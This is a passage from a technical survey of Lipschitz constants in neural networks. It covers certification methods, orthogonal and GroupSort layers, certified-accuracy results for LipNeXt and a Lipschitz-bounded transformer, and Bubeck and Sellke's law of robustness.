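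For small regions, the upper and lower bounds can almost meet. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a network with 30 layers of 128 units and random weights. Its product bound was about 3 × 10^10. The gradient at the centre of the ball had length 0.0015, which is a lower bound on the local constant. As they shrank the ball, the certified upper bound from Acc fell sharply at a radius of 1/25 and the one from Fast at 1/125. With smaller balls, both approached 0.0015, so the local constant was known almost exactly.

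A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L can also show that a better upper bound would not help. For the ten-layer convolutional network, L is at least 108, so the margin threshold √2·L·ε is at least 15.2 for a perturbation of length 0.1. If the network's margins are all below 15, even the exact global constant cannot certify any image. The only options are to use local constants or to train a network with a smaller constant.

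The feasible sizes in the last table are those that the experiments above reached, and faster computers or better solvers would extend them.

| Method | Guarantee | Norm | Feasible size | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | upper bound, if each layer's constant is certified | any, if the layers' norms match | any | grows exponentially with depth |
| SeqLip, all patterns | upper bound | ℓ2 | about 20 units per layer | treats each activation layer separately |
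| SeqLip, greedy | none | ℓ2 | AlexNet | can fall below a valid upper bound |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | upper bound | ℓ2 | tens of layers with tens of units | allows impossible combinations of active units |
| LipMIP | exact in general position | mainly ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 60 to 70 hidden units | exponential running time |
| Fast-Lip | local upper bound | any ℓp | milliseconds for 60 hidden units | loose for large regions |
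| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | local upper bound | ℓ2 | 70 layers of 100 units, fully connected | little gain for large regions |
| Sampled gradients | lower bound, away from switching points | any | any network with computable gradients | misses narrow steep regions |
| CLEVER | none | any ℓp | large image classifiers | errs in both directions, and gradient masking defeats it |

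## Training for a small constant, and how small it can be

For a trained ten-layer network, the best upper bound on L can be more than a thousand times the best lower bound. We can remove much of this uncertainty by designing the network so that the product bound is close to L. In the usual design, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so L is also at most 1.

The product bound is exact when every weight matrix is orthogonal and every activation preserves the length of gradients. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Under these conditions the network's Jacobian also preserves length, so the bound and the true constant are both 1. Certifying an image then takes one pass through the network to check whether its margin exceeds √2·ε.

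*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network gave the image a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to 0. The network's L must therefore be at least 103. A network with L at most 1 had a margin of only about 0.34 on the same image, but that margin guarantees that no perturbation smaller than 0.24 changes the label.

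### Penalties, normalisation and orthogonal layers

The simplest method adds the size of the Jacobian at sampled inputs to the training loss. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) note in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that networks are often easy to train this way, but the penalty does not enforce a limit everywhere. The network can still be steep between the sampled inputs.

A second kind of penalty acts on the weights. Parseval networks add a multiple of the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix, which is zero only when every singular value of W is 1. Training also minimizes the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05 after training, the product bound is 2.65. This bound is valid if we certify each layer's norm after training, but we could not have guaranteed it beforehand.

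Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This gives a certified bound only if the computed norm is not below the true norm, and power iteration can underestimate it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable errors in the reference software for one certification method. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than the software had left uncertified.

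Spectral normalisation also controls only the largest singular value. It rescales a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.2 to have singular values 1, 0.25 and 0.05. A signal that shrinks to a quarter of its size in each of ten layers ends up about a million times smaller, so the network's output may change far more slowly than a Lipschitz bound of 1 permits.

Orthogonal layers avoid this by setting every singular value to 1. Anil and colleagues use an iteration by Björck and Bowie, whose simplest version replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. The result is between −1 and 1 for every s from 0 to 2, so a matrix that starts with a spectral norm of at most 2 has a norm of at most 1 after one or more steps, in exact arithmetic. Anil and colleagues use two or three steps during training and at least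 15 at the end.

Other methods build the orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters. For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal, so ordinary gradient descent can change θ freely without breaking the limit on the Lipschitz constant. In two dimensions, the exponential is a rotation by the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ.

| Method | What it controls | Certified bound by design |
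|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | slopes at sampled inputs | no |
| Weight penalty | all singular values, approximately | no |
| Spectral normalisation | largest singular value | only if the estimated norm is not too low |
| Orthogonal layers | all singular values | yes, apart from numerical errors |

### Why ReLU restricts these networks

Anil and colleagues consider single-output networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations act on each unit separately, never decrease and have a slope of at most 1. They prove that such a network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The theorem covers networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations.

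This is because no layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards from the output, so the gradient can have length 1 at the input only if no layer shortens it. A ReLU deletes the part of the gradient that passes through an inactive unit. The gradient therefore keeps its length only if every unit that affects the output is active, and a ReLU network in which those units are always active is linear.

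The earlier network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x| with two layers of spectral norm √2. If we scale both layers to norm 1, the network computes |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope.

GroupSort, the activation that Anil and colleagues propose, divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| exactly:

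1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2) and has norm 1.
2. Sorting puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x| and also has norm 1.

Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with bounded weight norms can approximate every function with L at most 1. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not immediately extend to the Euclidean norm.

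Residual connections also make ReLU less of an obstacle than the theorem suggests. For example, a residual layer can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has constant 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and others that, on a closed and bounded region, residual ReLU networks with L at most 1 can approximate any single-output function that also has L at most 1. Brau and colleagues know of no proof for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers need.

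### Certified accuracy on images

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies these ideas to networks with up to two billion parameters. Its optimiser updates each orthogonal weight matrix by multiplying it by a nearly orthogonal matrix, so the weights stay close to orthogonal. Calculating this second matrix exactly takes a lot of computation, so for small updates the optimiser uses only the first few terms of a series. With the shortest version of the series, each update can raise the largest singular value by at most about two parts in ten million. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), the program replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

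Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels of the image by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wraparound preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The statement is false for very small images. On a row of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances. The statement is true for a k by k filter if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, which covers the usual cases.

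The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, that Hu and colleagues report. AOL and BRONet are earlier networks with L at most 1. Perturbation sizes are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
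| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate on unperturbed images but worse at the two larger perturbations. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and training on additional images from a generative model reverses it. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert, who found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

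The largest perturbation in the table has length 0.42, so these certificates say little about the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which permits 1.74.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for perturbations of 36/255 and 1. Each pair in the next table gives accuracy without perturbation, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
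| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6, 35.0 | 18.8, 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3, 37.6 | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3, 40.7 | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9, 40.3 | 40.2, 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0, 41.2 | 41.0, 22.4 |

The improvement of about 8 percentage points at ε = 1 is over a network one-fortieth of the size. At ε = 36/255, LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet when neither uses extra images, but only 0.5 points ahead of the BRONet that uses them, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Size helps within the LipNeXt family. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not raise it.

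A perturbation of length 1 is also small for an ImageNet picture. At a resolution of 224 by 224, the picture has about 150,000 colour values, and a perturbation of this length spread equally over them changes each by less than one brightness step.

Hu and colleagues train in a low-precision number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. A careful user would certify the norms of the trained weights again in higher precision.

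### How much accuracy does a small constant cost?

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that the loss function and its temperature, rather than the small L itself, explain much of the accuracy loss in these tables. The temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates differences between scores.

Dividing a network's scores by L leaves every predicted label unchanged, so a network with L = 1 can reach any accuracy that an ordinary network can. But dividing AlexNet's scores by its product bound of 36.2 million would shrink a margin of 10 to about 0.0000003, which certifies almost nothing. How much a limit on L restricts a network therefore depends on how far from each image we want the label to hold.

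Temperature matters because a network with a small L cannot produce large margins on images of different classes that are close together. If there are only two classes, L is 1, and two images of different classes are 0.5 apart, their margins add up to at most 0.71, or 0.35 each if they are equal. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise, is then 0.53 per image at temperature 1, compared with 0.69 for a network that gives both classes equal probability. At temperature 0.01, the loss is practically zero.

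A high temperature can also lead training to weights that misclassify some images. Suppose one setting of the weights gives two images margins of 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and −0.1. At temperature 1 the average losses are 0.644 and 0.609, so the second setting has the lower loss even though it mislabels one of the images. At temperature 0.01 the losses are about 0.00005 and 5, so the first setting has the lower loss. Brau and colleagues report a corresponding trade-off in practice, with a higher temperature raising certified accuracy for large perturbations but lowering ordinary accuracy.

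The LipNeXt results support this view. The two-billion-parameter network reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet when trained for perturbations of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for perturbations of 1. Both versions had the same design, size and limit on L. The 16-point difference came from the training settings, mainly the margin used in the loss.

The loss is only part of the explanation. Dividing the scores of an ordinary network by L proves that a suitable function exists, but a network of orthogonal layers may be unable to represent it, and training may not find it. The data also set a limit that applies whatever the loss. If two images of different classes are 0.5 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and keep both labels under every perturbation of length 0.26.

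### A transformer with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model can work with a small certified bound. They first compared two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with upper bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. Both were about 45% accurate on unperturbed images, so at this modest level of accuracy, making the bound about 500 times smaller did not reduce accuracy. The classifier with the smaller bound also kept its accuracy better under attack.

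Transformers need more changes, because dot-product attention has no finite constant on unbounded inputs and residual connections can double the bound at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues replace x + block(x) with a weighted average. In a network of N layers, the input gets weight (N − 1)/N and the block gets 1/N, so the result has constant at most 1 whenever the block does. They also scale down the attention scores, which gives attention a constant of at most 1 when its inputs have size at most 1. They measure size as the largest root-mean-square norm of any token, so their bounds are not Euclidean constants.

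They limit the weights after every training step. Their preferred optimiser, Muon, makes this easier because each of its updates has a known maximum spectral norm. If an update adds at most η to a weight matrix's norm and weight decay then removes a fraction λη of the result, the norm cannot settle above 1/λ.

The main experiment used 145-million-parameter transformers and text from the internet. Accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

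| Largest weight norm allowed | Upper bound on L | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

Newhouse and colleagues matched the baseline only by using four times as much text and accepting a Lipschitz bound of 10^264. The bound is so large because the guarantees for attention and residual connections weaken once activations exceed size 1, and the excess multiplies from layer to layer.

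The bound shows only that the true constant L is at most 10^264, so L could be 50 or a billion. Newhouse and colleagues point to the small activations as evidence that the model operates far from the worst case. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since a function can have small outputs and still be steep. For example, sin(1,000,000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its Lipschitz constant is a million. Only a lower bound could show that the true constant is large.

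The accuracy of 21.2% is probably due more to the limit of 1 on the norm of every layer's weights than to having L below 10. Dividing the baseline-level model's scores by 10^264 would lower its bound to 1 without changing any predicted token. On the much smaller task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be well tuned. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

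### The law of robustness

Is there a limit to how small L can be, however we train? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that there is one for models that fit noise in their training labels. Let v be the noise level, meaning the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs. If labels are +1 or −1 and a random 10% of them are flipped, v is 0.36. With high probability, every model in a class with p parameters whose mean squared training error is at most v − a satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

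L ≥ (a/√v) · √(nd/p)

Apart from independent examples and labels between −1 and 1, the theorem has three main assumptions. The noise level must be above zero. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change in them must change the model only slightly. Without this condition, a single number with enough digits could encode every function we might want. The last assumption is isoperimetry, which says that functions with a small L are nearly constant over most of the data. For some constant C and every function f,

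probability that f(x) is at least t away from its mean ≤ 2 · e^(−dt² / (2CL²))

This holds for points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and for normally distributed points with length about 1. For such points in 3,072 dimensions, a function with L = 1 typically varies by only about 0.018 around its mean.

#### The proof idea

Suppose a function f is fixed independently of the data, and the labels are random signs. The mean of f is at least 1 away from at least one of the labels +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, f reaches that label at a random input with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n examples have that label, so f fits all the labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²).

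If the class contains N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times the bound for a single function. Fitting is therefore very unlikely unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A class with p bounded parameters behaves like a finite class in which ln N is proportional to p, up to a logarithm. So p must be at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L must be at least about √(nd/p). The full proof replaces a perfect fit with the requirement that the model's outputs correlate with the noise in the labels.

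#### What the numbers mean

For n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and p = 10 million, √(nd/p) is 3.9. Bringing it down to 1 requires about 154 million parameters, d times as many as there are examples. Bubeck and Sellke show that this bound is close to the best possible. A sum of narrow bumps, one around each training input, fits any labels with a moderate L and uses n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, we can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. For p = 10 million, projecting onto 200 dimensions shrinks distances to about a quarter and raises L by a factor of 3.9.

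The value 3.9 describes how L scales and is not a proven minimum. With 10% of labels flipped, a perfect fit makes a/√v equal to 0.6, which lowers the value to 2.4. The logarithm has a larger effect. In the general version of the theorem, it divides the bound for a ten-layer network by more than 12, or by less if the product of the layers' spectral norms is moderate. The printed conditions also require about 390,000 examples for this noise level and 95% confidence, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a training set of 50,000.

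The limit also depends on the scale of the inputs. If the colour values of an image vary independently with standard deviation 0.25, images lie about 13.9 from their mean instead of 1, so the limit in pixel units is 3.9/13.9, or 0.28. Some networks in the tables above have L = 1, which is well above this limit, so the law does not prevent them from fitting noisy labels.

#### A complexity bound that uses both L and p

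Bubeck and Sellke also turn the argument into a bound on Rademacher complexity. For N functions with Lipschitz constant at most L and values between −1 and 1, and data from a mixture of k isoperimetric distributions, the complexity is at most a constant times the larger of

√(k/n) and L · √(C · ln N / (nd))

The bound applies to finite classes. Covering the parameter space extends it to a class with p parameters, and the second term becomes L · √(p/(nd)), up to logarithmic factors. In the example, this term is 0.26 for L = 1 and 1.02 for L = 4, while counting parameters alone gives √(p/n) = 14. Limiting L therefore makes the term smaller than the parameter-counting bound by a factor of √d/L.

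This bound shrinks as the dimension grows, whereas the covering bound for the input space becomes enormous. The two results are compatible because the class here has only p parameters, while the functions that made the bound useless on the corners of the cube could label every corner independently.

#### Without isoperimetry

The factor d in √(nd/p) requires isoperimetry. Suppose the inputs come from a fixed list of a trillion points on a sphere of radius 1, all at least 1 apart. A model puts a bump of radius 1/2 around each point, and each bump's height is a fixed random combination of 100,000 adjustable parameters, clipped to between −1 and 1. A sample of 50,000 examples almost certainly contains no repeats, so it gives 50,000 equations in 100,000 unknowns and the model can fit any labels. Its L is at most 2 in any dimension, while √(nd/p) is 39 for d = 3,072 and keeps growing with d.

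The theorem excludes this case because it allows a mixture of isoperimetric distributions only if the mixture has far fewer parts than there are examples. Bubeck and Sellke say they could prove a lower bound of order n√d/p under a weaker condition on the data, a Poincaré inequality. In the running example, this bound is 0.28 instead of 3.9.

Nobody knows how well photographs satisfy these assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension and compare the law with an experiment on MNIST by Madry and others. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts one to ten million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and a tenfold range for the dimension makes agreement easy.

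The experiment also measured accuracy on new images under attack, which the law does not cover. The law connects training error with L, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between these two quantities and robust generalisation as an open problem. The law also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise, for example because training stopped early. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

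The same reasoning suggests that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt has two billion, and certified accuracy was still rising with model size. That fits the prediction but does not test it, because the model mislabels more than 40% of unperturbed test images and may be limited by something other than parameter count.
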